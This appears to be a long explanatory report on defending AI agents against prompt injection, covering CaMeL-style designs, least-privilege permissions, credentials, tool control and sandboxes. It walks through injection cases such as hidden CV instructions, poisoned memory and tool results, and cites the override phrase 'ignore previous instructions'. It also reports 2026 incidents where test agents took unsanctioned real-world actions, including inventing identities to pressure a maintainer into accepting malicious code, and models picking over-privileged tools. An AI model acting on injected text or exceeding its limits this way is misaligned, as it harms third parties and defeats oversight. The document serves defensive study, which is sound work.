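CaMeL uses two models. Suppose a recruiter asks for a score for each CV and an email listing everyone who scored above seven. A privileged model sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that opens each CV, obtains a score, keeps the names above seven and emails the list to the recruiter. A quarantined model reads the CVs and returns the scores, but has no tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against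 the organisation's rules, which might forbid sending private data to anyone not authorised to see it.

The hidden line in the CV reaches only the quarantined model. It cannot add a step that forwards the other CVs, because the list of steps was complete before anything opened the file. This is very close to a parameterised query, which also sets the structure before adding the untrusted content.

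However, the candidate in the NCSC's own example can still cheat. The quarantined model has to read the CV to score it, and the hidden line may cause it to return a ten. The program, running exactly as written, then adds the candidate to the list. CaMeL protects the other applicants' data and the recruiter's mailbox, but it does not stop the candidate from getting an interview this way.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, one of which generalises CaMeL. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

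| Design pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action that is already in the set |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
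| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text and returns results that the planner handles without seeing them | Alter those results |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before the system reads any outside data, as in CaMeL | Alter the values that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence an earlier step, such as a database search |

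Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include CV screening among their ten case studies. If the system puts all the CVs into one prompt, a candidate can harm rivals too, for instance by adding a line that tells the model to ignore anyone who worked for a certain company. With map-reduce, a model reads each CV separately and fills in a form with fields such as years of experience, and the system ranks the forms. A candidate can still raise their own score but cannot affect anyone else's. The researchers observe that a candidate could do as much by sending a particularly good-looking CV. Employers already face this risk from exaggerated CVs.

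Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are less hopeful about agents that can take on any task. They think such agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable guarantees while relying on the current class of language models.

### What the protection costs

Estimates of how much useful work CaMeL prevents vary widely between tests. Narisetty and colleagues quote the original results on AgentDojo, a simulated set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of the tasks while under attack, compared with 84% without it, and no injection covered by the design succeeded. The agent also processed nearly three times as much text with CaMeL, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

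Peters-Gill and colleagues found a bigger drop in performance on 112 professional tasks that several agents carry out together. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection cut the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. Better models seem to write better programs in advance, so the drop may continue to shrink.

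The harshest result comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which sets 60 tasks in which an agent has to change its plan along the way. An online shop may ask the customer to log in first, or a service may email a code that the agent has to enter. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed none of the tasks with any of four models, because CaMeL's program is complete before the agent discovers what the website requires. Without any defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks when nobody was attacking it, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded.

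Every task in AgentDyn needs this kind of replanning, so a score of zero does not predict what would happen in an ordinary office. AgentDojo has the opposite problem, because only 6 of its 97 tasks need it. An employer that screens CVs the same way every week has tasks much more like AgentDojo's, while a personal assistant that books travel on unfamiliar websites has tasks more like AgentDyn's.

Chang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Luna on 40 AgentDojo cases, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. They then rewrote the cases so that the injected text matched the subject of the user's request, took effect only under a stated condition and aimed to change content without changing which tools the agent used. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded without a defence. With CaMeL, one succeeded, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter that uses an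 LLM to find and remove injected text, three succeeded and the agent completed 90%. The difference between one and three successful attacks means little in a sample of 40, but the difference in completed tasks is large.

### Where the guarantee runs out

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on labelling text correctly as trusted or untrusted, and the labels can get lost. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched records, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. A user asked them to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague named Julie. The researchers had planted an instruction in the records to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinating agent treated the records as untrusted, but it included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user.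 The messaging agent sent the summary to both Julie and the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired the flaw by making agents pass instructions and data to each other through separate channels. Across the five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents, and none with the repair. The repair lowered the share of completed tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. They had switched off CaMeL's rules on where data may go, since any choice of rules would have been arbitrary, and a suitable rule might have stopped the message to the outside address.

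An agent's memory can cause the same loss of labels. Chang and colleagues explain that if a malicious document gets an agent to save a rule, that rule may return in a future session looking like trusted guidance. A defence that tracks where text came from only within the current session will miss it, so the system also needs controls on what the agent may write to its memory.

Nobody has yet attacked these designs as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues attacked the earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, have begun by testing Progent, a system that checks every tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote specifically to bypass it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They describe this as one small data point, from a weak model and a single handmade attack.

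### Whether CaMeL refutes the NCSC

The NCSC's claim can be read strongly to mean that no one can guarantee anything about a system containing an LLM, and CaMeL disproves that reading. If the software works as designed and the labels are right, a hidden instruction cannot make a CaMeL agent take a step that was not in its program. This guarantee does not depend on the model resisting the attack, so more persuasive wording does not help an attacker get around it.

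CaMeL is better evidence for David C's actual argument than against it. Its design assumes that an attacker can confuse the model, as the article recommends, and does not try to fix the model itself. Even so, it is a weaker remedy than parameterised queries are for SQL injection. A parameterised query works because the database never has to interpret the surname. An agent usually has to interpret something to do its work, so some model has to read the hostile text, and its output may be wrong. CaMeL also makes some tasks much harder and others impossible, whereas parameterised queries let websites do everything they did before.

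The NCSC's claim that prompt injection cannot be fully fixed holds for language models and for agents with open-ended jobs. It is too pessimistic for narrow systems with predictable steps, where careful design can rule out the worst outcomes and leave only a risk of wrong answers.

### The NCSC's four steps

David C groups the practical advice under four headings.

The first is awareness. Many, but not all, courses for developers of AI systems cover prompt injection. Security teams and the managers responsible for the risk also have to know that no product will remove it entirely. In the recruitment example, the head of human resources would have to know this as well as the IT department.

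Secure design matters most. David C wants developers to rely on safeguards that work the same way every time and contain no LLM, and recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A model reading a CV could then do no more than the candidate could. This rule came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Narisetty and colleagues trace a very similar idea to Biba's integrity model, an older security rule under which a program that reads less trusted data loses the right to authorise more trusted actions.

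Applied strictly, the rule would stop an invoice agent from paying any supplier whose email it had read. Splitting the work as CaMeL does can avoid this, because the part that decides to make a payment never reads the email. Simpler systems can limit the damage by restricting what the agent is permitted to do and which networks it can reach.

The next step is to make attacks harder. David C mentions Microsoft's research on marking data so that a model can distinguish it from instructions, and the simpler method of putting outside text in labelled tags. Microsoft's technique, Spotlighting, is one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed more than 95% of the time. Against a standard attack not adapted to it, Li and colleagues found that Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate from 37.8% to 27.6% with GPT-4o and from 11.9% to 3.8% with Claude Sonnet 3.5, but increased it slightly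 with the open model Llama 3.3. Spotlighting takes little enough effort to be worth using, provided that nobody relies on it.

The last step is monitoring. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning, if the organisation logs them. However, a patient attacker can practise elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues found that 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen did not work on any of the closed models, which offers some reassurance. But an attacker who knows which commercial model a company uses can often rent access to the same one.

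### Filters and the joint guidance

Research supports David C's warning about filters that block known bad phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections did not look harmful. Some read like routine notes about office procedure, and a detector that caught them would also reject a lot of legitimate text. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

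Filters can also block too much. In Li and colleagues' tests, the Protect AI detector reduced the tasks GPT-4o completed from 53% to zero even when nobody was attacking, because it could not tell helpful instructions on a website from malicious ones. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that models themselves often avoid an injected instruction by dropping relevant content along with it. For example, an employer hiring a security specialist could miss a good applicant whose CV quotes a typical attack to describe their research. The paper concludes that no single filtering policy suits every organisation, because the best choice depends on whether a hijacked system or a missed passage would do more harm.

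The joint guidance of May 2026 nevertheless recommends injection filters and input sanitisation (cleaning incoming text before a model sees it) as partial measures. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, among the established principles that organisations should apply to AI. This is consistent with the NCSC article, which also accepts techniques that make attacks less likely to succeed. A conflict arises only if an organisation uses a filter to justify giving an agent more power, for example by letting a recruitment agent send external email because a detector now checks the CVs.

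Some kinds of cleaning also work much better than others. Removing invisible text would defeat the white lettering in David C's example without removing anything recruiters could have read, but the candidate could still put the same instruction in plain view, worded as part of a personal statement. Reducing each CV to a few numbers and fixed categories is stronger, because a field that only accepts a number cannot hold an instruction. However, the employer loses everything in the CV that does not fit the form.

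### When a language model is the wrong choice

David C's article suggests that a system may not be a good use for an LLM if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. An organisation can test this before taking any of these measures by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, then asking whether it could accept the worst result.

The CV scorer probably passes, because the worst outcome is that an unsuitable candidate gets an interview and the interviewer finds out. An agent that reads emails from strangers and can change the company's payroll bank details fails, even if its model resists 99.5% of attacks. The company could have a person approve each change or let conventional software handle changes through a form. If neither is practical, the NCSC's advice amounts to not building the agent.

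## Least privilege for agents: permissions, credentials and tools

If an attacker who fools a model can use every tool the agent has, the agent's permissions largely determine how much harm a hidden instruction can do. Provision 2.6 of DSIT's Code requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that an AI system's permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed".

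A permission that an agent needs can still be dangerous. A room-booking agent has to write to the office calendar, but the same permission might let it cancel every meeting in the building. The risk assessment should identify this, and the fix could be to let the agent change only the bookings it made.

### Assessing everything an agent could do

In the Implementation Guide, Sotiropoulos says this assessment should cover "all possible model states, not just the designed or expected ones", because an agent's actions are not fully predictable and an attacker may coerce it. Testers cannot do this literally, because a language model accepts any text and they can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

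Sotiropoulos's practical suggestions are more manageable. A developer can work out what would happen if the agent used its connections to other systems in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. The developer could also give a security specialist a list of those connections and their permissions, and ask what harm the agent could do to the organisation with them. Neither exercise involves predicting what the model will do. The specialist assumes that any permitted action might happen at any time.

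Permissions that look harmless one by one can be dangerous together. Suppose an agent can read customer records and open web pages, but cannot change anything. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains that instructions on a malicious page could make this agent add private data to the next web address it visits, which would leak the data without any write access. Opening a link can also trigger a confirmation or a password reset. The number of combinations grows quickly, from one pair of tools for an agent with two to 780 pairs for an agent with 40, not counting longer sequences.

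### Why an agent's needs are hard to list

An employer can list roughly what access a payroll clerk needs. Clerks often have more than that, but the excess tends to do little harm because they never use most of it. The access an ordinary program needs is even easier to list, because its developer can read the code to see which systems it contacts, and a payroll program will make much the same calls every month.

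A general-purpose agent receives tasks in everyday language and works out the steps itself. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers store code in repositories. If the user connects it with an older type of access token, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository the user can access. The assistant needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository.

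An agent's excess permissions matter because strangers can post text in public repositories. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading the one public repository would have prevented this. But that token would be too limited if the user's next task were to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, or to work in a different repository.

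Any fixed set of permissions that covers all these tasks will therefore be too wide for most of them. Provision 2.6 is much easier to apply to an agent with one job, such as checking invoices, because its developer can list the access it needs almost as they would for an ordinary program.

### How excess access turns a small fault into a large one

In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker who took over one minor tool could change contracts and approve payments. The organisation had given the agent such broad access in order to reduce friction.

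The harm from the compromised tool depended on the agent's access. If the agent had only been able to draft orders and compare quotes, the same fault might only have produced some misleading quotes.

The patching agent that deleted firewall logs at an insider's request had broad write access to the file system so that it could install updates. The wording "as required for functionality" gives less protection here than it appears to, because an agent that installs updates by writing files may well need wide access. A better design would only let the agent trigger the company's existing update system to install a patch signed by the software's maker. The agent could then do the same job without being able to delete logs. Developers applying 2.6 should therefore question how the agent performs a function before they accept the permissions that the function seems to require.

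ICAEW describes a press report that an Amazon Web Services engineer let an AI agent try to resolve an issue by itself in December 2025, and that the agent disrupted a cost-tracking system for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "a misconfigured role", meaning a group of permissions that had been set up wrongly, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. Even by Amazon's explanation, someone had granted more access than the work required.

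### Whose authority the agent uses

A user can lend an agent their own access, or the organisation can give the agent its own identity and permissions.

Giving an agent a user's own access is quick to set up, but the agent can then do whatever the user can, and its actions are recorded as the user's. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to online services, warns that investigators may be unable to tell whether the person or the agent was responsible. Its members report that private equity firms have connected AI assistants to email with their partners' credentials, and that insurers have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. A customer who disputed one of those decisions might be wrongly told that a person had made it.

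In its interim advice, the NCSC recommends a unique identity for each agent. The agent can then have less access than any employee, and the organisation can disable it without locking anybody out. The joint guidance adds a trusted registry of agents. Systems block any agent or key not in the registry, and staff periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running, which should reveal any agent that a department set up and forgot.

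Giving an agent its own identity creates a different problem if it has more access than the people it serves. A personnel agent that can read every salary might reveal one to a junior employee who asks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take, so security teams also have to verify on whose behalf it is acting. The US standards body NIST similarly wants an agent's entitlements bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. The safest arrangement is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person behind the request have permission for it. The patching agent would then have refused the insider, who was not in the IT team.

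Separate identities alone do not make an attack visible. An investigator reading the procurement agent's logs would have seen which agent approved the payments, but not that an attacker was steering it.

### Credentials that expire or stay out of reach

According to Turner, the NCSC counts every credential available to an agent as part of its blast radius, including API keys, logged-in sessions and OAuth grants. A user creates an OAuth grant by clicking "allow" when one online service asks for access to their account on another. These grants are easy to forget, and some keep working long after the user stops using the service.

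The NCSC advises giving credentials the shortest viable lifetime. A key that expires after an hour is useless to an attacker who later copies it from an old log file. For high-impact actions, the joint guidance recommends issuing the credential only when the agent needs it and revoking it as soon as the task is complete. Expiry protects much less against prompt injection, because the agent acts on the hidden instruction while its credentials are still valid.

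A proxy, a separate program that sits between the agent and the outside service, can keep the credential away from the agent altogether. The agent sends a request to read the mailbox without a key, and the proxy adds the key and passes the request on. A hidden instruction cannot make the model reveal a key that never appeared in its prompt or environment. However, the proxy will also add the key to harmful requests unless the organisation sets rules about which requests it forwards.

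### Checking every call

The joint guidance describes a customer support agent that kept acting on approvals the system had checked only at start-up. To avoid this, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend verifying identity and authorisation for each request through one central point. They also recommend that the agent provide fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call.

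*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates least privilege into five levels. In the case of an agent that pays invoices, they would work like this:

| Level | What the system decides |
|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Whether the agent can see the payment tool at all |
| Invocation | Whether the current step calls for a payment |
| Argument | Which account the money may go to, and how much |
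| Data | How much of the bank's response returns to the model |
| Delegation | Which of these powers a sub-agent may receive |

Limits on the arguments an agent can pass to a tool often matter most. An agent with permission to make payments could send £50,000 to a stranger, whereas one that can pay only the amount on an approved order, to an account already on file, is of almost no use to a thief.

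### Dropping to the level of whoever wrote the text

Under the rule David C quotes, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent processing a stranger's email would therefore lose access to the company's privileged tools.

The rule works only if the framework can identify who wrote each piece of text, which is not always obvious. If a finance director forwards a supplier's message, the director sent the email but the supplier wrote most of it. The cautious approach is to apply the lowest privilege level held by anyone whose words are in the prompt. This also applies when an agent summarises 30 messages from 30 people, since the least trusted of them could have written an instruction that affects the rest.

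The agent's privileges also have to stay low after it has finished with the email, because the text remains in the prompt and a hidden instruction could use any powers restored for the next step. Parkinson and colleagues treat a session as tainted until the system discards everything the model has read. The agent should therefore handle a stranger's email in one session and start a clean one for work that needs more access, and its memory must not carry the text across.

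### Choosing and controlling tools

Under provision 3.1.2, Developers have to manage the risks of AI models with functions that the system does not need. DSIT's example is a model that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that uses only one. Sotiropoulos suggests disabling or blocking the unused features and including them in the threat modelling. A support agent that needs only text but still accepts images, for instance, could receive an instruction inside a picture, which a text-only filter would miss.

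The provision concerns what a model can do, so it covers an agent's tools only by analogy. The reasoning still applies well to tools, because a delete function that nobody uses brings no benefit and an attacker can still call it.

Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and call them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that counted tens of thousands of MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools. Among so many, an attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name very similar to a legitimate tool's. The joint guidance calls this squatting. An agent that searches for tools while it works might install the malicious one without anyone seeing the name.

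The joint guidance recommends that organisations keep an allowlist of approved tools and versions and regularly verify that they are secure. Limiting agents to approved versions matters because a tool that was safe when approved may change in its next update. This limit also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review and approve new versions promptly. If the tool runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier may be able to change the tool's behaviour without changing the version number, and an allowlist would not detect that. Checks on what the tool can access and what it returns would still apply.

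The Code allows a System Operator to use a tool or other component without good documentation or security, but the operator must justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier exists (7.2). It must also carry out a risk assessment and have mitigating controls (7.2.1). A small firm that adds a free tool from a public directory will probably have done neither.

Because agents tend to favour tools with persuasive descriptions, the joint guidance recommends a standard format for tool descriptions, without persuasive language. An organisation that controls its agent's prompt can rewrite the supplier's descriptions itself, for example by changing "The fastest and most reliable way to manage all your files" to "lists the files in one folder".

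In test scenarios from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), many models chose tools with more power than the task required, even though the tool descriptions were neutral.

Tool results can also contain malicious instructions. The framework adds each result to the prompt, so a compromised currency converter could return an exchange rate followed by a request to email the customer list to someone. The joint guidance calls for validating tool responses. This is easy for a currency converter, because the framework can reject anything that is not a number. But a web search returns ordinary prose, and no simple check can separate useful sentences from malicious ones. The agent should therefore treat search results as untrusted and have few permissions while it reads them.

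### Sub-agents and separate roles

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* sets the rule that a sub-agent receives no more authority than its subtask requires. This is stricter than the simplest method, in which an agent passes on all its access to any sub-agent it creates. If a manager asks an agent to prepare a sales report and the agent creates a sub-agent to collect last month's figures, the sub-agent needs to read one table but doesn't need access to the manager's email.

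The joint guidance recommends prohibiting any unapproved delegation that lacks an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Here the record would show that the manager authorised the agent, which authorised the sub-agent to read the sales table until five o'clock. The access might outlast the report if it had no expiry time. If the sub-agent were found reading other tables, an investigator could not easily tell who had allowed it without the recorded chain.

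The agencies also recommend separating duties between roles such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator. They do not describe the roles in detail, but the names suggest that one agent plans the work, another reads information and a third acts. In a purchasing system, the Reader could open suppliers' emails but not spend money, while the Actuator placed orders without seeing the emails.

This division limits prompt injection only if the Reader passes very little to the Actuator. A free-text summary may contain the supplier's hidden instruction, much as a planted instruction passed between separately protected agents in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test. A form with a product code, a quantity and a price is far safer. A dishonest supplier could still put a false price on the form, so conventional software should check it against the contract.

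### An email assistant for a small firm

Suppose a lettings agency with six staff wants an assistant to answer enquiries about flats, and the owner connects it to their own email account and accepts all the permissions it requests. This is nearly as bad as giving an email assistant write access to any inbox, which the joint guidance cites as an example of overly broad permissions.

| Permission | Why the firm might want it | What one hostile email could do with it |
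|---|---|---|
| Read all the owner's mail | To find earlier correspondence | Collect tenants' bank details and copies of passports |
| Send mail as the owner | To answer enquiries | Tell tenants to pay their rent into a different account |
| Move and delete mail | To keep the inbox tidy | Remove the hostile email and any worried replies |
| Change mailbox settings | To set out-of-office messages | Forward all future mail to the attacker |
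| Read and edit shared files | To attach the right documents | Copy tenancy agreements or alter the invoice template |
| Open web links | To check property listings | Leak data through a web address or follow a password-reset link |

The attacker does not need to steal a password. The email might look like an ordinary question about a two-bedroom flat, with a paragraph below it about how the office handles its records. If the model follows that paragraph, the attacker gains roughly the owner's access and authority in the firm. The forwarding rule is especially harmful because it would keep working after the owner noticed something odd and switched the assistant off.

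Excess permissions can cause harm even without an attacker. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, mentions a security researcher who lost all their emails because an agent did more than it should have.

The agency can reduce the damage in stages. Each control in the following table is added to the ones above it.

| Control | What the attacker loses | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
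| The assistant gets its own account, with access only to the enquiries mailbox | The owner's mail, the shared files and the ability to write as the owner | Read, delete or forward enquiries and send mail in the firm's name |
| Its only tools are reading mail, replying and viewing free calendar slots | Deletion, forwarding rules and web links | Send other people's enquiries to any address |
| A proxy adds short-lived credentials | Any key that would work later or from another computer | The same as before, while the assistant is running |
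| It can reply only to the sender of the message | The fake rent notice to tenants | Receive other people's enquiries, because the attacker is the sender |
| It sees only the conversation that it is answering | Other people's enquiries | Get an inaccurate or embarrassing reply |
| A member of staff approves each reply | Most of the bad replies | Hope that a busy employee misses one |

Restricting an assistant's replies to the sender protects against data theft only if the assistant has no access to information the sender should not know. The privilege-drop rule therefore limits the assistant's access to what the sender could find out. When a stranger asks about a flat, for example, the assistant can see only the address, the rent, the free viewing times and the stranger's own messages.

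Parkinson and colleagues describe a related test, the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or communicate externally in the same session. The original assistant had all three. An enquiries assistant has to read strangers' emails and reply to them, so it is sensible to remove its access to sensitive data. If the owner wants to find an invoice that a plumber sent in March, the assistant has to search old mail, including mail from outsiders. It can do that in a separate session that cannot send anything and shows the result only to the owner.

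Some risk remains after all six controls. Someone who has broken into a tenant's email account will look like the tenant, and the assistant will discuss that tenant's affairs with them. A prospective tenant might also get the assistant to offer a lower rent, which could be awkward for the firm even if the offer was not binding. Staff approval partly addresses both problems, and the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends it before an agent sends external email or deletes data. If staff do not approve the assistant's emails, the firm could limit it to filling in a standard reply with the address, rent and viewing times.

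### Whether tight permissions make agents useless

The lettings agency has given up some convenience, since its assistant no longer tidies the inbox, attaches files or follows up with tenants who have not replied. A critic could argue that an agent is valuable because nobody has to specify its steps in advance, and that an agent with three tools is barely an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* accepts that this flexibility is the attraction, and explains that it tempts developers to give agents broad sets of tools and credentials at the start.

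Evidence on unused access weakens the objection. Parkinson and colleagues cite a security vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. Neither figure is about AI agents specifically, and some unused permissions may still be valuable, such as the right to restore a backup after a fire. But the figures suggest that organisations could usually remove a lot of access without anyone noticing.

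In a study of agents, Yang and colleagues tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios, each with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools. Any of the six could complete the task, so a model never needed a higher-privilege tool. To check a calendar, for example, a model might have one tool that reads the calendar and another that can access the user's whole workspace, including email and files.

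Six of the 11 models used a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Developers have released more capable models since, which may do better given the pattern across the 11.

Tool failures made the problem worse. The researchers made some of the lower-privilege tools return temporary faults such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The test counts even the last group as failures because a third suitable tool was still available. A human administrator might well have done the same after two errors, so that number partly reflects a strict definition. The result still matters when setting permissions, because real services fail often and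 an attacker may be able to make one fail.

Telling the models to prefer lower privileges helped, but less so after failures. Further training on this problem substantially reduced unnecessary use of higher privileges and largely preserved the models' general abilities. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, also finds that models use unnecessary privileges under ordinary conditions, with no attacker. Models often chose a tool that covers many resources at once when they could have used a narrower tool several times.

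These results support enforcing permissions outside the model, because a model may use a powerful tool when it doesn't need to. They also show that some restrictions would not stop an agent from completing its task, since a narrower tool would have been enough. Yang and colleagues built every scenario so that the narrower tools were sufficient, so the results can't show how often this is true in real work.

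The objection is stronger when an agent's tasks vary. If its permissions are narrow and it has to ask for each extension, the user has to review every request. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but a person who approves nearly every request is a weak safeguard against the rare unreasonable one.

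Several research systems try to set an agent's permissions automatically for each task. PAuth derives them from the user's request, so a request to summarise one repository's issues would give the agent read access to that repository. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may ask for more than the user intended. AgenTRIM instead filters the available tools at each step. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) lists other systems, including MiniScope, which works out a hierarchy of permissions and limits the agent to what the task needs.

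Parkinson and colleagues propose giving each agent a small baseline of access and letting it gain more temporarily, within limits that its owner sets in advance. Each grant of extra access expires and uses part of a budget that refills over time. More powerful access uses more of the budget. In their illustration, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. A multiplier also increases the amount used as the session approaches a forbidden combination. Under the Rule of Two, the multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three risky properties is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses any access that would add the third, however much of the budget remains.

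The agent sees these costs and can choose a route that uses less of its budget, or give access back. A coding assistant could borrow write access to one repository to fix a build without asking the user, then lose it afterwards. But if the same session had read both strangers' comments and private code, it could not get any access that would let it publish. A hijacked agent might ignore the costs, so separate software, which issues the credentials, enforces the budget and the limits. The proposal is still a design and leaves open how well it would work in practice.

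If a firm uses an agent for a narrow task, tight permissions do little to limit it, and the objection is mostly about the inconvenience of setting them up. They do limit a general assistant, and researchers have not agreed how to measure the loss. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests should count wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. An organisation can reduce the loss by setting permissions for each task or session instead of once for the whole agent. Provision 2.6 allows this, because access "required for functionality" can mean what the current task requires.

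## Sandboxes and network limits

Permissions limit what an agent can do with the systems an organisation connects it to. An agent that runs code or opens web pages may also reach computers that nobody considered when setting those permissions, and a sandbox is meant to prevent this. The NCSC covered sandboxes in its interim advice of 20 August 2026, after several test agents had acted on systems outside their tests that summer.

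### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed these incidents within a few weeks of each other. ICAEW reported that, in OpenAI's case, agents broke free of their restrictions and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, later independently reviewed the events of 26 June to 13 July. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the companies' disclosures were a stunt to show off their models. That motive is unlikely to apply to AISI, which does not sell models.

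AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of an exercise in which agents, using seven different models, had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project, during which it invented identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer. A maintainer spotted the code and refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

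The activity began on 25 July, and for three days the main obstacle to it was that strangers were cautious. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its security team's general monitoring flagged unusual data transfers leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

AISI now expects staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. This was only part of the cause, since agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as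 models improved.

The 10 runs out of 122 are not an estimate of how often an office agent would do such things, because an office agent has a different task and normally keeps its filters. Willison (2026), one of the two programmers behind the privilege-drop rule, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the missing filters.

The NCSC responded on 4 August. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards from the outset and real-time oversight, and warned that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough" (UK Defence Journal, *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*). The statement did not discuss individual cases, but UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* connects it with the disclosures by all three organisations. The interim advice followed 16 days later. In October, the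 Cabinet Office said the government was working with the NCSC and AISI on how to respond to incidents involving agents, and would look at how organisations could report near misses (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

### Why a model's own safeguards are not enough

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many also filter inputs and outputs. Turner reports that the NCSC accepts these measures as a baseline but warns that they can fail or prove insufficient where the risk is higher. If a failure would do more harm than an organisation is prepared to accept, it should add controls of its own. The NCSC's examples include classifiers, which are models that sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable, and deterministic provers, which check actions by fixed logic and give the same answer every time.

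Safeguards inside a model only make bad behaviour less likely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives figures for some of the better ones. On a prompt injection benchmark, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. A separate safeguard in Anthropic's coding tool catches roughly 83% of actions that go further than the user wanted. That might be good enough for an agent that drafts minutes, but it is poor protection when an agent can delete a company's backups.

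A model can't always tell that its instructions are malicious. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving the coding tool a routine-looking set of instructions that included sending login details to an outside address. The tool sent the details in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the tool's own user, so they did not look like an attack. Blocking unapproved outgoing connections would have stopped the transfer, regardless of who asked for it.

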